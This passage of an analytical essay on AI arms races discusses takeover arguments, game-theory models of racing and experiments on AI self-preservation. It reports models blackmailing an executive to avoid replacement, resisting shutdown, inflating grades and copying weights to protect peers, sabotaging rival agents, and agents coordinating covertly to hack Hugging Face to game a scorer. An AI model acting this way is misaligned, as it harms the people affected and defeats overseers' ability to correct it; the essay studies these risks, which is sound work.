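Bostrom also observes that people often follow moral rules or try to live up to a role instead of calculating which action brings the most benefit. Truman seems to fit this description. An AI system might lack such scruples, but its developers might also train it to have them. Some military leaders of the 1940s, though human, were prepared to attack first. Uncertainty also discourages people from taking drastic and irreversible steps, and a superintelligence might understand its situation better. That understanding would make it bolder only if an attack really was likely to succeed. A clearer view of the Soviet Union in 1946 might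 have given Truman more reasons to hold back.

Problems of internal coordination can also deter a group from seizing power. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred people in which sixty could seize power from the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then turn on the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five on the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to keep the existing rules. A single AI system with one set of aims would not have this problem, though many copies that had developed different aims might. There is little sign that fear of such a betrayal held anyone back in the 1940s. The people who wanted to use the bomb were held back because they did not control it. An AI system that controlled its own weapons would need nobody's permission, and a human leader who could replace officials and soldiers with obedient AI systems would need much less of it.

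Bostrom's last reason concerns the harm a takeover would do, and it seems the most persuasive because it requires no assumption about what the AI system wants. He imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to give up their weapons. Truman objected to the bomb because it killed defenceless people, and that objection would not apply here. A state might well use such an advantage, so American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence of what a state would do with one. The argument requires a much larger lead than the United States had over the Soviet Union.

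### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen uses this history to question people who want the United States to race China to AGI, some of whom call for a new Manhattan Project. He supposes that the United States wins by a year, or two at most. China would then know that AGI is possible, could copy or steal much of the method, and would have every reason to hurry. He asks what the United States would do in that year. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, seek the UN's approval for air strikes, or share the technology to buy China off. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth before the Chinese systems arrived.

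Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects. He thinks von Neumann's plan could in theory have preserved American supremacy, but that the government was never going to carry it out. He also rejects the answer that the AGI will think of something, because it may only suggest the options that the government has already refused.

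Gwern's question grew out of the physicist Steve Hsu's description of Chinese AI. A commenter on *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* thought Gwern had not reported that description quite accurately. Hsu had described people in China as quietly confident that nothing the United States did could stop the country's rise. If China is already racing, American restraint might not prevent a race, but the question of what to do with a one-year lead would remain.

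One possible answer is that a country may race to prevent anyone else from having a monopoly, which was the original reason for building the atomic bomb. That aim doesn't require the winner to stop its rivals afterwards. But it justifies racing only while a rival has a real chance of winning, and it gives no reason to expect that the winner would have lasting control.

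## Whether an AI system would act against its rivals

Truman decided how the United States used its atomic monopoly. If an AI system with a similar advantage escaped human control, the system itself would decide what to do about its rivals. Bostrom's comparison suggests that it might be bolder than a government, but it would still need a reason to act against them, and the reason usually given comes from a general argument about goals.

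### Why another system could be a threat

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would behave alike in some ways. His example is a robot built to play chess. It can't win games while switched off, so a capable enough robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care. For the same reason, it would resist attempts to change its goal and try to get more computing power.

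Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Staying in operation, keeping the same final goals and gaining resources all help with a very wide range of final goals, so Bostrom expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies the argument to power, which a system with the wrong goals might learn to seek because it is useful for almost anything. The argument doesn't require the system to feel fear or ambition, because a "goal" here is only a result that the system's actions reliably bring closer.

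A rival system with different goals might switch the first system off, rewrite its goals or take the computers it runs on. The first system would therefore do better if the rival never became strong enough to try. It could prevent people from building the rival, weaken it, or absorb it by taking over its hardware. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend this reasoning to people. They argue that humans would be no match for a superintelligence, but if they had built one they could build another, which would give the first a good reason to stop them.

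The argument can also work against an intelligence explosion. A system that tries to keep its goals has a reason not to build a smarter successor, unless it can make sure the successor will share them. If it holds back, a less careful rival may overtake it.

Whether a system would act against a rival depends on how far its goals reach, how likely it is to succeed, and whether it could get most of what it wants by making a deal. The chance of success it needs depends on what it expects to achieve if it leaves the rival alone. Suppose a system expects to achieve 40% of what it wants if it leaves the rival alone, 90% if it stops the rival, and nothing if it tries and fails. Trying is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 44%. If it expected 80% from leaving the rival alone, its chance would have to be above 89%. If its operators are about to delete it, it expects to achieve nothing by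 holding back, so any chance of success makes trying worthwhile.

A system with a small lead might wait before acting against its rivals, especially if a failed attempt would alert people to what it was doing. But waiting is risky if a rival is catching up. The argument that a system would act against its rivals is strongest for one that is far ahead but expects to lose its lead.

### Systems that only want to finish a task

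Current AI systems mostly work on tasks that end. A system whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday has no reason to act against a rival that might exist next year. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence*, however, that even a limited goal can have unlimited consequences. A system told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, and might keep acquiring resources to check. This seems avoidable if designers set a deadline or tell the system to stop once it is 99% sure.

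Yudkowsky and Soares reply more convincingly that developers do not choose a system's goals directly. Developers train it to succeed at hard problems, which rewards whatever habits lead to success, including persistence. They cite a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The target o1 was supposed to attack was not running because of a mistake by the testers, and o1 found another way to get the answer. Such persistence could lead a system to do far more than its task called for. But it does not show that the system has goals that last beyond the task, which it would need in order to care about distant rivals.

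Another objection is that developers train systems to obey their operators. If that works, people would decide whether to act against rivals, and the evidence from the 1940s would be relevant again. If it works only most of the time, a developer running many thousands of copies would still have some that disobeyed. Experiments can partly answer how often systems disobey and under what conditions.

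### Bargains between AI systems

Fighting wastes resources, so two capable systems would often both do better by making a deal. The political scientist James Fearon made this argument about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). One reason he gave for why wars happen anyway is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a promise after it grows stronger.

Suppose two AI systems are competing for all the world's computers. Today the leader would win a fight 90% of the time, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the computers by fighting. The leader can expect 80% from a fight and its rival nothing, so both would prefer a deal that gave the leader 85% and the rival 15%. But a year later the rival has partly caught up, and the leader would win only 60% of the time. The rival could now expect 30% from a fight, so it would no longer settle for 15%. A leader that expects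 this does better to attack today, even though both sides would have preferred the original deal.

AI systems might be better than states at solving this problem. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that an agent could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. A government cannot rewrite its own motives this way or let others inspect them directly. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might also help countries make binding commitments and monitor arms control agreements. But researchers cannot yet reliably read a large model's goals from its parameters, and a deceptive system might give its rival a harmless copy to inspect. It is unclear whether verification would become easier than deception.

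The two systems could also merge by jointly building a successor that pursues both sets of goals, with, say, 85% of the weight on the leader's and 15% on the rival's. Good guessed something similar, that American and Russian machines would connect themselves into one. A merger would avoid a fight, but it would still leave a single system in charge, and the people who built the two originals might get nothing. So the possibility of bargaining weakens the claim that the first system would attack its rivals more than it weakens the claim that everyone else would end up shut out.

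### Whether models resist replacement

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues. They gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model's instructions told it to promote American industry. It then read that the company was changing direction and that an executive would replace it with another system that afternoon. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

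Some models also resorted to blackmail when their replacement would pursue the same goal. This counts against the instrumental argument, which implies that a system should accept a successor that will do the same job at least as well. The models may have been imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. The scenario also strongly suggested blackmail, because it presented the affair and the replacement close together and left few other options. One version asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Lynch and colleagues knew of no such case in actual use.

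The experiment tests the situation in which, according to the argument, a model is most likely to act, because a model facing deletion in a few hours has nothing to lose, while the leader of a race would usually have a great deal to lose. The model also acted against a person who controlled its future, and its planned replacement played no active part.

Schlatter and colleagues (2025) reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while they still had a task to finish. Critics suggested that the models were confused by conflicting instructions to complete the work and to allow the shutdown. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by looking for inconsistency in a model's judgments. They showed a model test scores for two AI systems, one already in use and a slightly better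 candidate to replace it. The model judged each case twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. They counted it as self-preservation if the model argued for keeping the old system when it was in that role, but for switching when it was in the role of the new one.

The study tested 23 models on 1,000 such cases. Thirteen models were inconsistent in this way more than 40% of the time. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, but only 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Inconsistency was most common when the candidate was less than two percentage points better. In those cases, models in the old system's role cited costs and risks of switching that the scenario had not mentioned.

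Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as outsiders, to check whether they were just arguing for whichever side they had been given. The models' verdicts as the candidate usually agreed with their verdicts as outsiders, but the most biased models' verdicts as the old system often did not. That points to resistance to replacement rather than a general habit of self-promotion. It is weaker evidence of a motive, and Migliarini and colleagues do not claim to have found one. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which describes a different test, likewise warns that a model can choose to stay on without aiming to preserve itself.

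Adding a line that mentioned a competitor raised the rate by only about five points in two variants of one Qwen model. In one variant, repeated runs of the unchanged test differed by far more than that, so the increase there could easily be chance. When Migliarini and colleagues described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, the rate fell by 9 points in one variant and 17 in the other. Models may be more willing to accept a continuation of themselves, but the rate may also have fallen because a fine-tuned version is cheaper to switch to.

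The replacement's brand seemed to matter more than its scores. Migliarini and colleagues told models their real identities and gave them published scores for real competitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the better scores. This is the closest result to a preference against rival systems. It may come from what the model learned about product families, or from deliberate tuning by its developer. If the developer tuned the model this way, the result is evidence about the company rather than about the preferences AI systems tend to develop.

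By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every proposed replacement, including some with lower reported scores. Capability doesn't easily explain the difference between Claude and GPT-5.2, since both do well on difficult science questions. Training seems a likelier explanation, and it can make a model either more or less willing to be replaced. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned from example answers to treat their own operation as worth preserving. In new scenarios about shutdown and replacement, they argued for continuing to run, and in one highly rated case the model did this without refusing or deceiving anyone.

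Adding a line that told the model to accept replacement also lowered the rate, from 77% to 32% in the more biased Qwen variant and from 33% to 3% in the variant that reasons before answering. A rate of 32% is still high after an explicit instruction, though the model was judging a hypothetical upgrade and had no means of preventing it.

### Whether models protect or undermine each other

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports that models tried to protect other AI agents from being shut down, the opposite of what one might expect if AI systems regarded each other as threats. In some scenarios, a model had to grade another agent's work, knowing that a low grade would lead to the agent's shutdown. In others, it managed a server that held the other agent's parameters. Nobody asked the model to protect the agent, and it knew only how well the two had worked together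 in the past.

All eight models sometimes protected the other agent anyway. They inflated grades, disabled the shutdown or copied the agent's parameters to another server, up to 99% of the time. They did this more for agents that had cooperated with them, but also for some that had not.

A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models with either 50 or 100 runs per condition (the paper gives both figures). It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

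The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, it found no significant difference between protecting an AI and protecting a person. This makes loyalty among machines an unlikely explanation. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) mentions two others: models may pick up human ideas about loyalty from their training data, or they may apply their training against causing harm too widely. Either would explain why a model might protect a colleague, whether AI or human.

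These results are evidence against the idea that current models treat every other AI system as an enemy, but the colleague in these tests was not competing with the model for anything, and models can behave quite differently when they compete. In *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), 50 language-model agents submitted papers and reviewed one another's work over ten rounds. Ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five allies, and reviewers could sabotage a rival's paper. In two versions of the game, ring members running on a DeepSeek model took 75% and 80% of their opportunities for sabotage, compared with 12% and 20% for everyone else. The outsiders sabotaged about as often as agents in games without rings, so the increase came from belonging to a group.

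The rules of the game offered sabotage as an option, and a ring that wanted its members' papers accepted could gain from it. The result still suggests that a model's conduct towards another AI depends heavily on whether they are on the same side. In a race, many copies of one company's system might well treat each other as allies and a competitor's copies as outsiders.

Tests of outright attacks on other systems are harder to interpret. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models in five scenarios of "malicious competition", with 20 cases of each. In one, an agent that was short of memory could free some by terminating another agent's program. Gemini 3 Pro did this and presented it as routine maintenance. But the prompt included a statement that competition for limited resources commonly involved direct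 shutdowns, and an instruction to justify every action. The case shows that a model will attack another agent if its instructions suggest it, but not that it would do so unprompted.

Huang and colleagues also gave each model a risk score based on separate tests of its motives, its capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring. In the competition scenarios, the correlation between these scores and actual failures was 0.55, so the scores accounted for only about 30% of the variation. They are still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely.

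### The Hugging Face incident

Outside these experiments, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' conduct. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

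OpenAI had given each agent a hacking exercise, and many of the exercises could not be completed in the permitted way. The agents looked for other ways to get a passing score, and sought data held by Hugging Face that might show how the scoring worked. An AI model tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer, 89 with an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 with a wish to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these tags carefully, but they judged that the agents had attacked mainly to understand the scorer.

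The incident bears on whether limited tasks keep AI systems from doing harm, although the agents were not defending themselves against shutdown and Hugging Face was not a rival AI system. Each agent had a single exercise to complete. According to the tagging, 66 of the 100 also had a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted. As far as the investigators could tell, though, these ambitions all served the exercise, and the findings contain no evidence that the agents had plans for the world after the test.

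The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. It made no such check, and they could have passed with the answers they already had. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might be bolder than people because it understood its situation better. Here a misunderstanding led to the attack, and a system could just as easily misjudge a rival's plans.

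Several agents tried to help the others by volunteering for experiments that would probably end their own run or ruin their score, sometimes under pressure from agents that were recruiting volunteers. They behaved more like members of a team with a shared goal than like individuals with a strong drive for self-preservation. However, some of them thought they had little left to lose, and one reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

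Bostrom suggested that copies of an AI system that had developed different aims might have trouble acting together. These agents had separate tasks, yet within days they were dividing up work, holding vetoes over one another's plans and signing messages to prevent impersonation. These arrangements did not always work, and some agents ignored instructions or allowed only seconds for a veto. Still, the agents' cooperation suggests that a few conflicts between copies would not be enough to stop them from acting together. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which may explain part of this.

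Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but most carried on. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner under a pretext it considered manipulative. The investigators found only three to six agents that had considered reporting the attack to a human, and none that had tried.

These findings depend heavily on automated analysis. AI agents read most of the transcripts, made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions was noted.

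About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They were all trying to get the same thing from the same scorer, and one agent's success took nothing away from another. Two companies' systems competing for the same computers would have much less reason to cooperate.

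## Game models of the race and the laboratories' offers to slow down

Developers who believe that coming first matters greatly, and that being careful would slow them down, can end up taking risks they would all prefer to avoid. Three mathematical models show how this happens. In 2026 the leading AI companies began offering to slow down, and their conduct fits some parts of these models better than others.

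### How a close race reduces safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams trying to build the first AGI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

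A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team does not care who wins if its e is 0, and sees a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster if its e is 1. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second would have a high e even if it did not hate its rival.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. That is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so it would get about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

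s − D ≤ s × (1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the leader chooses an s of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. If the follower could make a binding promise not to overtake, the leader could be completely safe, and their payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. With the same lead and an e of 1, s falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. The follower would then gain nothing from this promise, because it gets nothing whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster.

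A large enough lead removes the danger. When e is 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can choose complete safety. A developer that considers itself careful might therefore want to stay far ahead to have time for precautions. But its rivals can reason the same way, and a follower that narrows the gap makes the leader less careful even if it never overtakes.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities vary at random. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range in which a team can make up for any lack of skill by taking no precautions.

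| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams usually makes the race riskier. When all teams' capabilities are public, this is because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability, with an average gap of 0.33 when there are two teams and 0.17 when there are five. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

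More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If there are two such teams, each expects to win half the time anyway, and cutting precautions would endanger that victory. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is right behind it, has more reason to cut precautions. In the table, public information (knowing every team's capability) is safer than private information (knowing only one's own) at low enmity. But if capabilities are spread between 0 and 2 and e is 1, the risk for two teams is 42% with public information and 33% with private information.

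This may not be a reason to avoid publishing reports on how fast companies are advancing. The ignorant teams in the model still know how capabilities are distributed, and they assume nothing worse. Real developers who cannot see a rival's work may imagine that the rival is further ahead than it is. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that teams need to agree to be careful.

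### Two countries deciding whether to hurry

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risks. Exactly one country builds AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, which is above 0 because it can still use the technology. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the system or war between great powers.

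Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. A country can then expect these results:

| What the two countries do | If c is 10 | If c is 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 40 |
| Only the other accelerates | 30 | 0 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 each instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 40, neither country has a reason to accelerate first, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and the two countries can avoid the race if each is confident that the other will. In general, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

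(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

In the example the left-hand side is 20.

Mutual acceleration is stable in this model however large c is, because the model assumes that the second country to accelerate adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues note that later work could change this assumption. In the example, a country whose rival is already racing gains 20 by racing too. It would hold back if racing also raised its own expected losses by more than 20, which seems possible if two hurried projects are more likely to cause a catastrophe than one.

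In the model, the two countries also agree about the size of the danger, though real governments may not. Suppose one believes c is 40 and the other believes it is 10. The less worried country will accelerate whatever the other does, and the more worried one will then accelerate too, because it prefers 20 to 0.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until someone builds AGI. Each country earns some income from its existing AI in every round, and it can threaten to race permanently if the other breaks an agreement. Suppose c is 10, and racing together would earn the countries the same income as holding back together. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will keep the agreement unless cheating would earn it more than about 9 extra in the one round before its rival reacts. If the chance is 50%, any extra income makes cheating worthwhile.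 An agreement to slow down is therefore easiest to keep while AGI seems far away. It also works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

### Deploying a system at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at the end of the race, when two players could each deploy AGI. The leader pays I to deploy its system, which is safe with probability π. A safe system is worth V, and the follower gets a share, S, of that value. An unsafe one costs each player R. The two can expect:

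Leader: (1 − S) × πV − (1 − π) × R − I

Follower: S × πV − (1 − π) × R

The cost of disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S) × π), which does not depend on R.

Suppose S is 0, π is 80%, I is 10, R is 200 and V is 50. The leader then expects to lose 10 and the follower 40. Both would be better off if nobody deployed the system, but a player who is sure its rival will deploy does better by deploying first. If the disaster were twice as bad, the leader would expect to lose 50 and the follower 80, so leading would still be better by 30.

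Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, to 62.5, where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. If R is 400, the upper end rises to 112.5, so a greater danger makes the region larger. Tan concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led people to change the payoffs.

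That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy. Tan presents this assumption as the main difference from the model by Abraham and colleagues, which covers an earlier stage when the players can still choose whether to race. If the rival might also wait, the size of the disaster matters again. In the example, the leader should wait if the chance of its rival deploying is below 25%. If the disaster is twice as bad, the leader should wait if that chance is below 62.5%. A frightening accident could therefore slow a race if it convinced each side that the other had become more cautious.

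Tan also considers a player who believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks the rival's system has a 70% chance of being safe, compared with 80% for its own, it expects to lose 60 by letting the rival go first. Leading is then better by 50 instead of 30. Tan calls the extra 20, which is R multiplied by the difference in safety, the "saviour premium". The people most worried about a disaster can therefore have the strongest reason to race, and two rivals can each believe that their own system is safer, even though they cannot both be right.

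One remedy is to make the leader pay a penalty for an unsafe system. The penalty would have to be 2R, twice the loss each player would suffer in a global disaster, to make the leader wait until deploying the system would benefit the two players together. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much money, but a smaller penalty would still help. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, giving the follower 44% of it would have the same effect as the full penalty.

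### What changes if the loser also gets something

All three races become less dangerous when coming second is less bad. In each example in the table, only the loser's prospects change.

| Model | If the loser gets little or nothing | If the loser gets more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues, lead of 0.2 | e = 1: 80% risk of disaster | e = 0.2: no risk |
| Abraham and colleagues, c = 10 | B = 20: accelerating always pays | B above 60: both can stay at the baseline |
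| Tan | S = 0: players deploy once V passes 12.5 | S = 44%: players deploy once V passes 112.5 |

Some results in the models hold even if the winner doesn't take all. In Tan's model, R cancels out for any share below half, because the disaster is shared and the rival is certain to deploy. In the RAND model, mutual acceleration remains stable as long as the first country gets any more than the second. A prisoner's dilemma can also arise without a belief in permanent dominance. If the second country gets 60 and c is only 5, each country still does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. People who think the dangers are small might race for an ordinary commercial advantage.

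Players also act on the payoffs they expect, so a team that wrongly thinks second place is worthless will take the 80% risk as readily as one that is right. If developers were persuaded that a follower would still do reasonably well, they might become more careful without signing any agreement. However, none of the three models gives the true payoffs, and the examples here use round numbers that nobody has measured.

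### Pauses by a single company

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin described the change as abandoning the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, in a list of criticisms that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

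The new policy resembles s = D/e because the company, like a leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, has room to be careful only when it is well ahead. The policy therefore offers the least protection when the race is closest and, in the model, most dangerous.

Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little because it "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026). The argument is more convincing for long pauses than for short ones, since a company that is three months ahead can stop for two months and still be ahead.

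OpenAI did pause training on its own. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused again in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

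None of these steps depended on what another company did. They seem to count against Tan's prediction about warning shots, since a pause followed a limited accident. But Tan's model also predicts that a private cost will make a developer more careful, and much of the cost of such an accident falls on the company responsible, which may face lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. A system that ignores its limits is also hard to sell, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to fix the problem before going on. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence that a company would give up its place in the race to reduce a danger it shares with everyone else.

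### Offers that depend on others

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown across the industry. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his two reasons, that AI was becoming better at building more advanced AI and that the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly AI agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

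Amodei proposed three steps, which Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* sets out:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where necessary.
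3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything down. The other two would, but they need the agreement of companies or governments that might refuse. Downes doubts that the proposals match the danger Amodei describes. That doubt seems fair if the proposals lead only to evaluators. The first step could still make the second more likely, because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. In the RAND model, too, an agreement lasts only if cheating can be detected.

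Depending on what they publish, the evaluators could also give rivals the kind of information that makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A report that a company is following its safety rules need not reveal how capable its newest system is, but it would be hard to check an agreed limit on capabilities without revealing something about what the system can do.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised that OpenAI would adopt the same kind of evaluation. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal. Elon Musk endorsed the essay too, but later added, according to Outlook India, that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would limit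 misuse by customers, but a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, and its rivals would know less about its progress.

Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). There would be less need for an agreement if every company held back the models it found dangerous, but in all three game models, competition makes each developer less willing to do this.

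Donald Trump rejected the idea, repeating that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto quotes Altman's reply that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, which was a joke but also an attempt to offer him a different prize. Someone who values winning highly and thinks the shared danger is small is in the position of the less worried country in the RAND model. If Trump's view decides American policy, China has little reason to expect restraint from the United States, whatever the heads of the companies say.

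The response from China was also hostile. The state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei may not have intended this, but a slowdown could have that effect, because a shared slowdown lengthens the leader's lead in time. If both sides halve their speed on the same day, a three-month lead becomes a six-month one. A follower might refuse an agreement for that reason, even if it takes the dangers seriously.

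### Racing in order to set an example

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". The company tries to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that competition pushes other companies to copy its practices. He says he has asked recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

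If safety attracts good researchers, it raises a team's capability, and the trade-off between safety and speed becomes less severe. This could not happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where every precaution makes a team slower. Some precautions probably do help in this way. The most important one, which is to stop training a system that looks dangerous, seems less likely to help, because the company loses time that a good reputation may not make up for.

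thezvi objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set this example, and that other companies are likely to copy both. Calvin's list includes the company's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up its own research. It also includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", which comes close to Tan's saviour premium. Yet Amodei's later essay, as thezvi reads it, accepts that a company can lead by example from second place. If so, setting an example is not a reason to be first.

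Amodei answered Calvin with his own list. According to thezvi, it includes delaying the Mythos model, strictly filtering biological information, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Several of these choices cost Anthropic money, and the delay may have reduced its lead. Supporting export controls and refusing to sell to Chinese companies also fit an ordinary race between countries, since both make it harder for China to catch up. Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for its aims, but not that it would let a rival get ahead.

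### What the companies have carried out since

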